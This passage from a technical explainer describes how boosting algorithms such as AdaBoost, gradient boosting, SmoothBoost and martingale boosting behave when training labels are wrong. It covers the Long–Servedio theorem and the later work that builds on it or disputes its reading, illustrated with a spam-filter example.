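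To check the cause, Dietterich tracked the weights on a medical data set in which 560 of 2,800 training examples had wrong labels. The mislabeled examples' share of the total weight rose quickly from 20% to about half and stayed there, so a mislabeled example had on average four times the weight of a correctly labeled one. The individual trees ended up with error rates near 45%, close to guessing.

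The mislabeled examples end up with about half the weight because each update puts half the weight on the examples where the latest rule disagrees with the label, and a nearly perfect rule disagrees mostly with wrong labels. An accurate weak learner can cause this in a single update. If the first round found a perfect filter, the ten wrong labels among 1,000 emails would go from 1% of the weight to 50%. Decision trees are much more accurate than the "buy now" rule, so with them the wrong labels gain weight faster than the first table shows.

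### Current gradient boosting

Few people now run AdaBoost on C4.5 trees. The usual choice for tabular data is gradient boosting, in libraries such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Gradient boosting fits each new tree to the gradients of a loss, which indicate how far and in which direction to move each example's prediction. With the logistic loss, which is common for two labels, the gradient is the difference between the label (0 or 1) and the predicted probability. Its size never exceeds 1, whereas AdaBoost can increase the weight of one example relative to another without limit. A mislabeled example therefore influences the next tree no more than any other badly misclassified example does, but it keeps influencing new trees after the model has learned the others.

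Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise*, followed this process in XGBoost. On a data set with seven varieties of dry bean, they made 10% of the training labels wrong, trained for 100 rounds and recorded what the model predicted for the mislabeled examples. At first it mostly predicted the true labels, but as training continued it came to repeat the wrong ones. The model became as likely to predict the wrong label as the true one after about 95 rounds when the errors were spread evenly over the other varieties, and after about 60 when each variety was always mislabeled as the same other variety. In runs with 30% wrong labels, accuracy on correctly labeled test data fell as training went on, so stopping early is a useful precaution. Each experiment was run only once, so the exact round numbers are not very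 reliable, but the order of events matches what the weights in AdaBoost would suggest.

How much accuracy boosting loses to wrong labels depends on the data. Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, trained several boosting methods on eight common data sets, with the original labels and with 10% of them flipped at random. Average error rose from 18.3% to 22.3% for AdaBoost, and from 18.7% to 21.9% for LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss. On single data sets the increase ranged from one to six percentage points, often no more than the spread between repeated runs. Su, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ITBoost*, tested newer software at its default settings, including XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, and found that all of these methods lost accuracy as the share of wrong labels rose. They used only one data set for this test and were promoting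 their own method, so the result is better evidence that accuracy falls than of how much it falls.

These losses are noticeable but moderate. They are hard to avoid by discarding the examples with large gradients because, as Su and colleagues point out, a large gradient can mean either a wrong label or a correctly labeled example that is hard to classify. Eisenbürger and colleagues ran into this problem on a data set of forest types with 30% wrong labels. Of the examples that one of their detectors flagged as mislabeled, 58% actually were. Removing or relabeling the examples that their detectors flagged lowered test accuracy from 76.9% to between 72.6% and 74.6%.

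### The theorem of Long and Servedio

LogitBoost and another variant, MadaBoost, use a gentler loss than the exponential, partly to reduce the effect of wrong labels. But Long and Servedio (2010) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that, in the worst case, no convex potential loss is gentle enough to solve the problem.

Long and Servedio's theorem covers what they call convex potential boosters. These algorithms choose votes to minimize the average of φ(yF(x)), where y is the label, F(x) is the total vote and φ is a fixed function called the potential. The potential φ(z) must be convex and never increase, its derivative must be continuous and negative at zero, and it must approach zero as z grows. AdaBoost uses φ(z) = e^(−z), LogitBoost uses ln(1 + e^(−z)), and MadaBoost uses 1 − z for z ≤ 0 and e^(−z) for z > 0.

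The theorem applies to every such potential and every rate of random classification noise between zero and one half. For each combination, there is a small data set on which boosting efficiently finds a weighted vote of the available rules that classifies every example correctly if the labels have no noise. With noise at that rate, the vote that minimizes the average potential is wrong about the true labels of half the examples.

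The data set has four examples, all with the true label +1. There are two rules, and each returns a number between −1 and 1 whose sign is its answer and whose size is its confidence. The number γ is small and depends on the potential and the noise rate. The last column shows the votes that minimize AdaBoost's loss when γ is 0.045 and 1% of the labels are wrong.

| Example | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Copies | Total vote at the minimum |
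|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.82 |
| Penalizer | γ | −γ | 2 | −0.018 |
| Puller | γ | 5γ | 1 | 0.85 |

Rule 1 is right about all four examples, so a booster could use it alone. With clean labels, raising its vote, α₁, lowers the loss on every example and can bring it as close to zero as desired.

Flipped labels limit α₁. Rule 1 has a confidence of only 0.045 on the penalizers and the puller, so α₁ would have to be about 51 to give them a total vote of 2.3, the best value when 1% of the labels are wrong. At that α₁, each flipped copy of the large-margin example would incur a loss of e^51, more than 10²². Only one copy in a hundred is flipped, but that is enough to keep α₁ below 3. Rule 1 then gives the other three examples votes of about 0.13, hardly better than no vote. Using rule 1 alone, the booster cannot bring the average loss below 0.719.

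It can lower the average loss by adding rule 2. Each unit of α₂ moves the vote on the puller by 5γ in the right direction and the vote on each of the two penalizers by γ in the wrong direction. At first this reduces the loss, because the puller gains more than the penalizers lose. The average loss reaches its minimum, 0.677, at α₁ = 2.82 and α₂ = 3.22. Since α₂ is larger than α₁, the total vote on each penalizer is negative, and the classifier gets these two of the four examples wrong.

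The weights at this minimum show the same loss of edge as in the spam example. The large-margin example has 99 correct copies for every flipped one, but the flipped copy holds 74% of the weight. Rule 1 is right about every example's true label, but its edge is exactly zero when each answer counts in proportion to its confidence, because its losses on the flipped copies cancel its gains on the correct ones. Rule 2 also has zero edge, so boosting has nothing left to add.

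### Why it works for every convex potential

The argument does not rely on AdaBoost's exponential. Let N = (1 − η)/η be the number of correct labels per wrong one, and let

Z(a) = Nφ′(a) − φ′(−a)

be the rate at which the loss on an example changes as the vote a for its true label increases. At a = 0 this rate is (N − 1)φ′(0), which is negative, so some confidence always pays. But as a grows, φ′(a) approaches zero, while convexity keeps −φ′(−a) at or above −φ′(0), a positive number. Beyond some finite vote, extra confidence in the truth therefore costs more on the flipped copies than it saves on the correct ones. At the minimum, both partial derivatives are zero:

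Z(α₁) + 2γZ(u) + γZ(v) = 0 and 2Z(u) = 5Z(v),

where u = γ(α₁ − α₂) is the vote on the penalizers and v = γ(α₁ + 5α₂) is the vote on the puller.

Long and Servedio look for a solution in which α₂ = (1 + γ)α₁. The penalizers' vote is then −γ²α₁, which is negative. For any γ, they can choose α₁ to satisfy the second equation, which leaves only the first. As γ approaches zero, the left side of the first equation is positive, because Z(α₁) is positive and the other terms vanish. For large γ it is negative, so it must be zero somewhere in between, and they show that this happens at a γ below 1/6. Because the loss is convex, a point where both derivatives are zero is a global minimum.

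In the theorem, γ depends on the potential and the noise rate, so 1% of wrong labels does not necessarily ruin boosting on a given data set. For AdaBoost's loss, solving the two equations shows how small the correct margin γ must be for this construction to work. The penalizers end up on the wrong side when γ is below about 0.074 with 10% wrong labels, 0.051 with 1%, and 0.034 with 0.1%. Reducing the error rate a hundredfold only roughly halves the threshold, much as a careful labeler gained only a few rounds in the spam example.

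The damage also depends on which examples are mislabeled. In this data set, nearly all of it comes from flipped copies of the large-margin example, the easiest of the four. Mazuelas and Álvarez tested a similar error on a credit data set by flipping the labels of the training examples with the largest margins. AdaBoost's error rose considerably faster than with random flips. A labeler who occasionally gets an obvious case wrong, perhaps by clicking the wrong button, may therefore harm a convex booster more than one who errs on borderline cases.

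Because the proof uses rules with graded confidence, Long and Servedio also ran an experiment with rules that only output yes or no. They built data sets of 4,000 examples with 21 such rules, on which an equal vote of all 21 classifies every example correctly, though often by only 11 to 10. They then flipped each label with probability 0.1 and ran each booster for 100 rounds. Over 100 data sets, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, and the gentler potentials of LogitBoost and MadaBoost lowered it only to 30% and 27%. The equal vote would have an error of at most about 10%, even with the flipped labels counted as mistakes.

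### Early stopping and bounds on the votes

Stopping early works in the bean experiments because XGBoost learns the true pattern before it learns the mistakes. The theorem still covers early stopping, because Long and Servedio construct a case in which the booster reaches the bad classifier first. The loss depends only on the lengths of the votes and the examples and the angles between them, so rotating all the examples around the origin rotates the minimum with them. Long and Servedio rotate the four examples until the minimum lies along one rule's axis, then prove that the loss initially falls most steeply in that direction. In the first round, the booster picks this rule, gives it the vote that minimizes the loss, and reaches the global minimum, where the classifier gets half the examples wrong. Later rounds don't change the classifier, so stopping early doesn't help.

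Another common precaution, L1 regularization, limits the sum of the absolute votes to some bound C, which also limits the loss on flipped examples. Long and Servedio test it on a different data set with two positive examples, on which the two rules return (2γ, −γ) and (−γ, 2γ). The first example has slightly more weight, 1 + ε against 1. Equal votes for both rules classify both examples correctly. But if γ is tiny compared with 1/C, every total vote the bound allows is close to zero, where any smooth potential is nearly a straight line. Raising the vote on an example that is already right then lowers the loss nearly as much as raising it on one that is wrong. The booster therefore lowers the loss most by putting the entire budget on rule 1, which classifies the heavier example correctly and the other one incorrectly. Its error is just under one half.

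Noise plays hardly any part in this second construction, because the margins are so thin that the same bound would cause the same failure with perfect labels. Raising the bound fixes this when the labels are clean, but when some are wrong, raising it far enough brings back the first data set's problem. Long and Servedio fix the bound C before the booster sees any data. They suspect that adapting it to the data would not help either, but they did not prove this.

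A potential that is a straight line everywhere has the same weakness. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − z, is convex but falls below zero for large votes, so the theorem does not apply to it. If the size of the votes has a fixed limit, random classification noise does not change which classifier minimizes this loss. However, Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, give a simple data set with correct labels on which that classifier misclassifies half the examples by weight, no better than a coin toss.

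### Is convexity to blame?

Many later papers cited the theorem as proof that convex losses fail under noise, and researchers designed non-convex ones to get around it. Yishay Mansour, Richard Nock and Robert Williamson disputed this reading in a paper they first circulated as *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) and published as *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters Irrespective of Model Choice* (2023).

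They first ask why minimizing a loss such as the logistic loss does no better than a coin toss on the noisy version of the four examples. This seems odd because such losses are designed so that the best possible prediction also minimizes them. Every example still has the label +1 with probability 1 − η, which is more than one half, so the best prediction is +1 everywhere, and it is right about every true label.

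With 1% wrong labels, AdaBoost's average loss would be lowest, at 0.199, if the total vote were 2.3 on every example. A weighted vote of two rules cannot achieve this, because a vote of 2.3 on the large-margin example requires α₁ = 2.3, while the same vote on the other three requires α₁ = 51 and α₂ = 0. The lowest average loss the booster can reach is therefore 0.677. The loss is convex in both cases, but the model cannot set its confidence separately for different examples.

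Mansour and colleagues demonstrate this with an algorithm called ModaBoost. In each round it selects a region of the inputs, calls the weak learner on the examples in that region, and changes the total vote only there. If the region is always the whole input space, the result is an ordinary weighted vote, and ModaBoost fails on the four examples as the theorem predicts. If the regions are the leaves of a decision tree, ModaBoost with the same convex loss builds a tree and reaches the best prediction in one round. Nearest-neighbor classifiers, which predict from the most similar training examples, also succeed. In small experiments with four different losses, trees and nearest neighbors found the best prediction at every noise level, while weighted votes dropped to 50% accuracy once γ was small enough. With more noise, this drop happened at larger values of γ, consistent with the thresholds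 above.

One round is enough for the tree partly because the test is easy. All four true labels are +1, so always answering +1 is correct, and the weighted vote would also have succeeded if it had included a constant rule. A slightly harder version removes this shortcut by adding a mirror image of each example, with both rule values and the label reversed. By symmetry, a constant rule then doesn't help, and the weighted vote fails exactly as before. A tree still needs only one split, on the sign of rule 1, so the conclusion holds without the shortcut.

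Long and Servedio's theorem is about losses that treat the two labels symmetrically. In their reply, Mansour and colleagues prove that weighted votes fail in the same way with losses that penalize one kind of mistake more than the other. They also prove that with enough noise, such a loss can lead to a classifier that is wrong more than half the time.

The two results are compatible. Long and Servedio prove that when the model is a weighted vote over a fixed, limited set of rules, even rare random errors can make boosting with any convex potential fail on some data. Mansour and colleagues prove that convexity alone does not cause the failure, since a convex booster with a richer model succeeds on the same data. Long and Servedio had noted that their argument depends on forcing a choice between many errors with small penalties and a few with large ones, and that a model whose confidence could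 be set anywhere could avoid this choice. They also pointed to existing boosters outside their framework that tolerate random noise.

A richer model also has drawbacks. The number of rounds in ModaBoost's guarantee grows as 1/(κ²γ²) for a weighted vote, where κ is the target error, but it can grow exponentially in that quantity for a decision tree. The proof that noise leaves the tree's answers unchanged also assumes that the algorithm has access to the whole distribution, so that each leaf has its true proportion of wrong labels. If the noise rate is below one half, the correct label then keeps its majority in any leaf where the examples share the same true label. This isn't guaranteed for a tree trained on 1,000 emails. If the tree keeps splitting until a leaf contains a single mislabeled email, that leaf will predict the wrong label.

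## Choosing a boosting method for the errors at hand

A booster can tolerate wrong labels only if its weak learner can still find rules that beat random guessing when some of its data is bad. The booster must also keep the errors in the data it passes on within the weak learner's limits. Those limits differ between kinds of error, so researchers have built separate boosters for malicious, random, Massart and agnostic noise.

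### Capped weights for malicious errors

Suppose 1% of the examples are bad and the weak learner keeps its edge as long as bad examples hold no more than 10% of the weight. *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise* (Servedio, 2003) uses this case to show what a cap on the weights achieves. If no example out of m has a weight above 10/m, ten times its starting weight, the bad ones can never hold more than 10%, whichever examples they are. If weights could reach 20/m, the bad examples could hold 20%, and the weak learner might find nothing useful. AdaBoost has no cap, so at an edge of 0.1, ten wrong labels among 1,000 can hold more than 10% of the weight after 11 rounds.

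Smooth boosting caps the weight that any one example can receive. Servedio's SmoothBoost algorithm needs three numbers in advance: the target error κ, the weak learner's edge γ, and a small margin θ, which he sets to γ/(2 + γ).

1. Give every example a score of 1 and a running total of 0.
2. Divide the scores by their sum to get the weights, and call the weak learner on the weighted examples.
3. For each example, add 1 to the running total if the new rule agrees with the label, subtract 1 if it does not, and subtract θ in both cases.
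4. Set the score to 1 if the running total N is below zero, and to (1 − γ)^(N/2) otherwise.
5. Stop if the average score is below κ. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The final classifier is an unweighted majority vote of all the rules. If κ and γ are both 0.1 and "buy now" is the first rule, the 400 emails whose labels it gets wrong keep their score of 1, and the scores of the other 600 fall to about 0.951. The weight of each of the 400 therefore rises from 1/1000 to only about 1/971, whereas AdaBoost would raise it to 1/800.

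No score exceeds 1, and the scores add up to at least κm in every round, so no weight can exceed 1/(κm). With κ = 0.1, this is the cap of 10/m in the example. The stopping rule also limits the final error. If the vote disagrees with an email's given label, that email has a negative running total and a score of 1. Once the average score of the 1,000 emails is below 0.1, the vote can disagree with fewer than 100 of their labels. The vote may also have learned some of the ten wrong labels, so its true error on these emails could approach 11%.

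### What the cap costs

κ sets both the cap on each example's weight and the bound on the final error, so a larger κ gives more protection against bad examples but a weaker accuracy guarantee. If a share η of the examples is bad, they can hold up to η/κ of the weight. To keep that share within the weak learner's tolerance, κ must be at least η divided by the tolerance. With 1% bad examples and a tolerance of 10%, SmoothBoost can guarantee only an error below 10%.

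Servedio proves that SmoothBoost stops in fewer than 2/(κγ²√(1 − γ)) rounds. This bound grows in proportion to 1/κ, while AdaBoost's grows only with ln(1/κ). The following table assumes an edge of 0.1 and a tolerance of 10%.

| Target error κ | Cap on each weight | Bad examples allowed | SmoothBoost rounds | AdaBoost rounds, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10/m | 1% | 2,108 | 116 |
| 5% | 20/m | 0.5% | 4,216 | 150 |
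| 2% | 50/m | 0.2% | 10,540 | 196 |
| 1% | 100/m | 0.1% | 21,081 | 231 |

With a lower cap on the weights, boosting would tolerate more bad examples, but it would then stop working. Suppose the weak learner always returns a rule that is wrong about the same 100 of the 1,000 emails and right about the rest. If no weight can exceed 4/1000, those 100 emails together never get more than 40% of the weight. The rule has an edge of at least 0.1 in every round, so the weak learner meets its guarantee, but the booster never corrects the 100 errors. To get an error below κ on m examples with an edge of γ, a booster must be able to raise weights above (½ − γ)/(κm).

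Servedio similarly concludes from the theory of malicious noise that SmoothBoost's cap is as low as possible, up to a constant factor. If a booster could meet the same guarantee with a cap 64 times lower, it would solve a simple learning problem at a noise rate that Kearns and Li proved too high for any algorithm.

The extra rounds are avoidable. Bun, Carmosino and Sorrell (2020), in *Efficient, Noise-Tolerant, and Private Learning via Boosting*, report that Barak, Hardt and Kale reduced the number of rounds to AdaBoost's level in 2009. After each ordinary update, the 2009 method checks whether the total of the scores is too small. If so, it multiplies all the scores by the same factor and lowers any score above 1 to 1, choosing the factor so that the resulting average is exactly κ. Bun and colleagues use a variant of this method for private learning, where the cap limits how much any one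 person's data can affect the result.

Smooth boosting can also need more data. *The sample complexity of smooth boosting* (Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues, 2024) compares the number of examples needed for 99% accuracy with m, the number the weak learner needs for an edge of γ. Existing smooth boosters use about m/γ² examples, and Blanc and colleagues prove that for some problems no algorithm can do much better, however slow it is. If the weak learner has an edge on every weighting, not just smooth ones, about m/γ examples are enough in principle. At an edge of 0.1, the two figures are 100m and 10m, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the known method for reaching the smaller figure is too slow to use, and efficient boosters without a cap on the weights also need about m/γ². The advantage of smooth boosting is that the weak learner never has to handle a weighting concentrated on a handful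 of emails. For some problems, efficient weak learners are known only for smooth weightings.

### How much malicious noise is tolerable

The example assumes a 10% tolerance, but Servedio also gives a weak learner whose tolerance he proves. It learns linear threshold functions, which add up weighted features of an email and compare the sum with a threshold. In its simplest form, it reverses the sign of every feature in emails labeled "good", then uses the weighted average of all the emails as its feature weights. Each email moves the average only in proportion to its own weight, so capping that weight limits how far a bad email can move the average. If the true function separates the two classes by a sufficient margin, this weak learner has an edge of γ as long as bad emails carry at most a fraction γ of the total weight.

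Its tolerance therefore equals its edge, so an edge of 0.1 gives the 10% in the example. Servedio proves that the boosted learner reaches an error of ε if the malicious noise rate is at most εγ/8, where γ is the edge and the division by 8 allows for unlucky samples and for error on new data. For an error of 10% at an edge of 0.1, the limit is one bad example in 800, rather than the one in 100 that εγ alone would give.

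No method can remove the effect of malicious noise entirely. Suppose an adversary controls a share η of the examples, and two candidate filters disagree only about newsletters, which make up a share ε of the genuine mail. If η = (1 − η)ε, the adversary can send one mislabeled newsletter for every correctly labeled one. The learner then sees both labels equally often, whichever filter is right, and can only guess. Kearns and Li used this kind of argument to show that, for many classes of rules, no algorithm can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η). With 1% malicious examples, this limit is 1.01%, about a tenth of the error bound that SmoothBoost guarantees with a tolerance of 10%.

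### MadaBoost and BrownBoost

MadaBoost is the method closest to SmoothBoost. It updates weights as AdaBoost does but never lets an example's score exceed its starting value of 1. Watanabe and Domingo, in *MadaBoost*, wanted a version of AdaBoost that could draw fresh examples in every round instead of reusing a fixed sample. Scores between 0 and 1 make this easy, because the booster can accept each new example with probability equal to its score. According to Servedio, MadaBoost needs at most 2/(κγ²) rounds, or 2,000 when κ and γ are both 0.1. SmoothBoost also accepts rules that express confidence, and its final vote is right by a margin on most examples. Servedio's linear threshold learner relies on both of these properties.

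Random noise can defeat MadaBoost, as it can other convex potential boosters, despite MadaBoost's cap on example weights. The cap helps only if the weak learner tolerates the share of weight on wrong labels that the cap permits. In Long and Servedio's experiment with 21 rules, the correct vote often won by only 11 to 10, which guarantees an edge of 1/42, or about 0.024. If the tolerance is no larger than this edge, 10% wrong labels would require κ to be at least 0.1/0.024, which is more than 1, so the guarantee would not apply.

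BrownBoost reduces the weight of suspicious examples. It adapts Yoav Freund's earlier boost-by-majority algorithm, which fixes the number of rounds in advance and reduces an example's weight when too few rounds remain to classify it correctly. Freund (2001), in *An Adaptive Version of the Boost by Majority Algorithm*, removed the need to know the edge by letting each round make an infinitesimally small contribution. BrownBoost gets its name from the equations of Brownian motion, which describe the process in this limit.

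The user sets a total running time c, which corresponds to a target error. If r is the current total vote for an email's label and s is the time remaining, the email's weight is proportional to exp(−(r + s)²/c). The weight is highest at r = −s and falls for emails with a more negative vote. An email whose label most rules disagree with therefore loses influence as time runs out.

BrownBoost gives up on emails that the rules keep getting wrong. This works well if those emails are mislabeled, but BrownBoost will also abandon emails that are correctly labeled and merely hard. Servedio points out that Freund's analysis does not establish whether BrownBoost's weights stay under a cap like SmoothBoost's, so Servedio's guarantee for malicious noise does not carry over. Each round also requires solving a differential equation. Freund gives one method that provably takes polynomial time and another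 that is much faster in practice but has no such proof.

### Random noise and routing by predictions

Random classification noise is much easier to handle when computing time is no concern. If each label flips with probability η, a filter with true error e disagrees with a share η + (1 − 2η)e of the labels. At η = 0.1, a filter that is wrong about 5% of emails disagrees with 14% of the labels, and one that is wrong about 20% disagrees with 26%, so the better filter still has the lower measured error. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains that random noise preserves the expected ranking of candidate rules, so with enough data one can pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. But finding that rule can be computationally infeasible even in simple classes.

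Boosting avoids the search, but AdaBoost's reweighting makes uniform label noise uneven. AdaBoost raises the weight of emails whose labels disagree with the latest rule. Among emails that the rule classifies correctly, these are the mislabeled ones, so the noise rate in that group rises. A booster can prevent this by grouping emails according to the rules' predictions, without looking at the labels. If an email's group depends only on its content, each group has the same noise rate as the whole inbox.

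*Boosting in the presence of noise* (Kalai and Servedio, 2005) builds on a booster of this kind by Yishay Mansour and David McAllester. Their booster produces a branching program, a flowchart in which each box contains a rule and each email follows one of two arrows depending on the rule's answer. Unlike in a decision tree, different paths can merge. The algorithm starts with all emails in one group, or leaf, and repeats two operations.

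- It calls the weak learner separately on each leaf and splits the leaf where the new rule helps most. The measure of progress is uncertainty, 2√(p(1 − p)) for a leaf where a share p of the emails is spam, averaged over the leaves according to how many emails they hold.
- It merges leaves with similar shares of spam if this adds little uncertainty. Without merging, the program could grow exponentially large.

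The weak learner must be trained on a balanced mix of spam and good mail, because if 80% of the emails in a leaf are spam, always answering "spam" gives an edge of 0.3 without distinguishing between emails. On a balanced mix, a rule with an edge of γ multiplies the leaf's uncertainty by at most √(1 − 4γ²), the same factor as in AdaBoost's error bound. But each split improves only one leaf, and merging leaves undoes part of the gain, so the bound on the number of splits and merges grows as 1/γ⁴ rather than 1/γ².

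### How balancing leads back to the noise rate

Balancing is the one step that has to use the labels, and it raises the noise rate. Suppose spam is the rarer class in a leaf, with a true share of p. Kalai and Servedio discard some of the emails labeled "good" until the true classes are equally common. This removes only good emails with the right label and keeps all those mislabeled "spam", so wrong labels are now more common among the truly good emails than among the true spam. The algorithm therefore also changes some "spam" labels to "good" at random, which makes the error rate the same in both classes. The new noise rate is

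η′ = η(1 − p)/(p + η − 2pη).

When 1% of labels are wrong (η = 0.01), balancing a leaf with 30% spam raises its noise rate to 2.3%. The rate rises to 8.3% for a leaf with 10% spam and to 33% for one with 2% spam. As the share of spam approaches 1%, the leaf's noise rate approaches one half, where labels carry no information. The algorithm therefore stops splitting a leaf once its rarer class is only slightly more common than η, and gives every email there the majority answer. That answer is wrong for at most about η of the emails, so the final error can come as close to η as desired but not below it.

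*Martingale Boosting* (Long and Servedio, 2008) introduces a method that reaches the same error with a simpler structure. At each stage, the method sorts emails into bins by how many earlier rules labelled them spam, and trains a separate rule for each bin. An email moves one bin to the right if its bin's rule labels it spam, and otherwise stays where it is. After T stages, the classifier labels the email spam if at least half of the rules on its path did.

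If every rule is slightly better than chance on both the spam and the good mail in its bin, a random spam email follows a random walk that drifts right, and a random good email follows one that drifts left. The chance of ending on the wrong side falls exponentially with T. Long and Servedio get such rules from an ordinary weak learner by first balancing the spam and good mail in each bin. They then randomly change some of the rule's answers so that it gives both answers equally often, which can halve its edge over chance.

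With random noise at rate η, martingale boosting reaches an error of η + τ after T = 8 ln(3/τ)/γ² stages. A final error of 10% with 1% wrong labels and an edge of 0.1 takes 2,806 stages. Since each stage has one more bin than the last, the full structure has T(T + 1)/2 rules, about 3.9 million, but each email passes through at most 2,806 of them. Some bins will stop early because they receive too few emails or contain nearly all one class.

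Boost-by-majority uses the same grid of bins but trains only one rule per stage, on emails weighted by how many earlier rules agreed with their labels. Long and Servedio could not prove that it tolerates random noise, and they suggest that having a separate rule in each bin is important for their own proof.

### Why boosting cannot pass the noise rate

Suppose 0.9% of all mail is spam and 1% of labels are wrong. Always answering "good" has an error of 0.9%. To improve on that, the booster needs information about the spam from the weak learner, so it has to assemble a mix in which about half of the emails are really spam. But only 47% of the emails labeled "spam" are really spam, because mislabeled good emails outnumber them. On any mix of different emails that the booster can assemble in this way, always answering "good" still does better than random guessing, so the weak learner can meet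 its guarantee with that answer and give the booster no information.

Kalai and Servedio turn this into a proof that efficient black-box boosting cannot, in general, reduce the error below η. A black-box booster can run the weak learner on any data but cannot inspect its code. The proof has to rule out two ways around the difficulty. First, the booster might repeat a few emails many times, in case half of them are spam, so the weak learner in the proof memorizes the majority label of every repeated email and answers "good" for all others. Second, the booster might learn the true pattern without the weak learner's help, so the proof uses a pattern that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random. Such patterns exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography relies on the existence of these functions.

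The limit applies only to efficient boosters, because a booster with exponential time could try every guess about which labels are wrong and run an ordinary booster on each corrected data set.

The noise-rate limit also depends on the definition of a weak learner, which lets "always good" count as a useful answer when spam is rare. Kalai and Servedio define a slightly stronger "okay learner", whose rule must have a positive covariance with the truth, meaning that it flags a larger share of spam than of good mail. A constant answer has zero covariance, so it doesn't qualify. With an okay learner, their booster can reduce the error as far as desired despite random noise. Boosting may therefore bring the error below the noise rate if the weak rules pick up real differences between the classes, even when one class is rare.

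Aslam and Decatur found another exception for weak learners that use labeled data only through averages, such as how often a phrase occurs in spam. If labels are flipped at random at a known rate, a booster can correct each average for the flips. This is consistent with the lower bound because the weak learner in Kalai and Servedio's proof also uses unlabeled examples, which Aslam and Decatur's method does not allow.

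### Massart noise and withheld examples

Under Massart noise, the chance that a label is flipped can differ between emails, up to a bound η. Suppose an adversary can choose which labels to corrupt within a random share η of them. Diochnos shows that choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels then needs no more data than if every label in that share were flipped. As with random noise, the difficulty is finding a good rule efficiently.

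The booster has to keep the right label more likely than the wrong one for every email, because a weak learner for Massart noise has no guarantee otherwise. Capping the weights does not ensure this. Suppose an inbox contains 100 nearly identical newsletters, of which 80 have the right label and 20 the wrong one. Diakonikolas and colleagues give an example a score of 1 if the current vote disagrees with its label and e^(−v) if it agrees, where v is the size of the total vote. Once the vote for the right answer reaches 2, each correctly labeled copy has a score of 0.135, for a total of 10.8. The 20 mislabeled copies still have a score of 1 each, so they now make up 65% of the group's weight, and the wrong label has become the more likely one for this newsletter even though no score exceeds 1.

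Putting a lower limit on the scores would prevent this. But the booster must still be able to reduce the weight of emails it already classifies correctly, or it may learn nothing new. Diakonikolas and colleagues solve this by removing such emails temporarily. When the total vote on an email exceeds a threshold in either direction, the booster withholds that email from the weak learner, along with any copies that have the opposite label. The rules already largely agree about these emails, so another rule that agrees would add little.

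The threshold depends on how much noise the weak learner can tolerate. If η is 0.2 and the weak learner needs a noise rate below 0.45, the threshold is 1.19. At that point, the 80 correct copies have a total score of 24.4 against 20 for the mislabeled ones, so the noise rate is 0.45.

Withholding emails could leave the booster confidently wrong about them, so it regularly compares its answers on them with the labels. If its answers disagree with noticeably more than a fraction η of those labels, it adds a vote against its current answers, which lowers its confidence and returns the emails to the weak learner. Otherwise, the emails stay withheld for the next round. The algorithm ends when it withholds almost all the emails.

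The method's final error, measured against the labels, is slightly above η. With a noise bound of 1% and a weak learner that again needs a noise rate below 45%, the theorem guarantees that the method can reach any error above about 1.44% against the labels. In the worst case, this is 1.46% against the truth. The number of calls to the weak learner grows as ln²(1/η)/γ², which is close to AdaBoost's rate. The data requirement is more demanding, since it grows as 1/(ηγ²) times the weak learner's sample size, ignoring logarithms and a separate term. At 1% noise and an edge of 0.1, that factor is 10,000.

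### The lower bound when most labels are right

The bound η can be far higher than the average error rate. If the labeler gets 10% of one rare kind of email wrong and makes no other mistakes, η is 10%, but only a tiny share of all labels is wrong. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that no efficient black-box booster can guarantee an error close to that tiny share, again assuming that one-way functions exist. In general, the error cannot fall noticeably below η.

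The reason is again that the booster has to balance the two labels. Suppose 9% of the mail is spam, and one good email in a thousand is of a kind that the labeler marks as spam 10% of the time. All other labels are right, so the best possible filter disagrees with only 0.01% of the labels. Without rebalancing, the weak learner can keep answering "good", so the booster has to reduce the weight of emails labeled "good" by a factor of about ten. Among the rare kind of good email, the 10% of copies with the wrong label then carry 53% of the weight, and the weak learner's guarantee no longer applies. The booster cannot tell these emails from other good mail, so it cannot leave them out.

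Lowering a labeler's average error rate therefore does not improve this guarantee unless the error rate on the worst kind of email falls too.

### Agnostic noise and a stronger weak learner

When the errors can follow any pattern, no algorithm can meet the ordinary definition of a weak learner, as with the two copies of a newsletter that had opposite labels. Agnostic boosting instead defines a weak learner by comparing it with the best rule available on the same data.

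The comparison uses correlation, which is 1 minus twice the error. It is 1 for a perfect rule and 0 for a coin toss, so it is also twice the edge. An agnostic weak learner must return a rule whose correlation with the labels is at least

γ₀ × (best correlation in the reference class) − ε₀.

The reference class is the set of rules we want to compete with. If the best rule in the class has an error of 10% on the current weighting, its correlation is 0.8. With γ₀ = 0.1 and ε₀ = 0.01, the weak learner must then reach a correlation of at least 0.07, which means an error of at most 46.5%. On the two contradictory newsletters, every rule has zero correlation, so the weak learner may return any rule.

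This definition is more forgiving when no rule in the class fits the data better than chance, but it is more demanding overall, because the weak learner must detect any weak agreement between the labels and a rule in the class, even if an adversary chose the labels. This appears to be computationally infeasible for some simple classes, and Diakonikolas and colleagues cite such a result for linear threshold functions. The guarantee for the final classifier is also relative to the best rule in the class, whose error is err*. The classifier's error is at most err* + ε. If a perfect filter is in the class and 1% of the labels are wrong, the learned filter disagrees with at most 1% + ε of the labels. Its true error can be as high as 2% + ε, since it may reproduce all the wrong labels and also make mistakes on another 1% + ε of the examples.

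Kalai and Kanade's 2009 booster changes labels instead of weights. As the vote on an email becomes more confidently correct, the booster more often replaces that email's label with a random one. This reduces the email's influence without changing the mix of emails, so the weak learner only has to work on the natural mix.

*Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* compares the amount of data that this and later boosters need. Ghai and Singh reduced that amount in 2024, and in 2025 they showed that unlabeled examples can replace many of the labeled ones. *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (2025) then proved a lower bound on the data needed and gave an algorithm that matches it up to logarithmic factors. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the complexity of the rules, and the methods define a weak learner somewhat differently, so only the orders of magnitude are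 meaningful.

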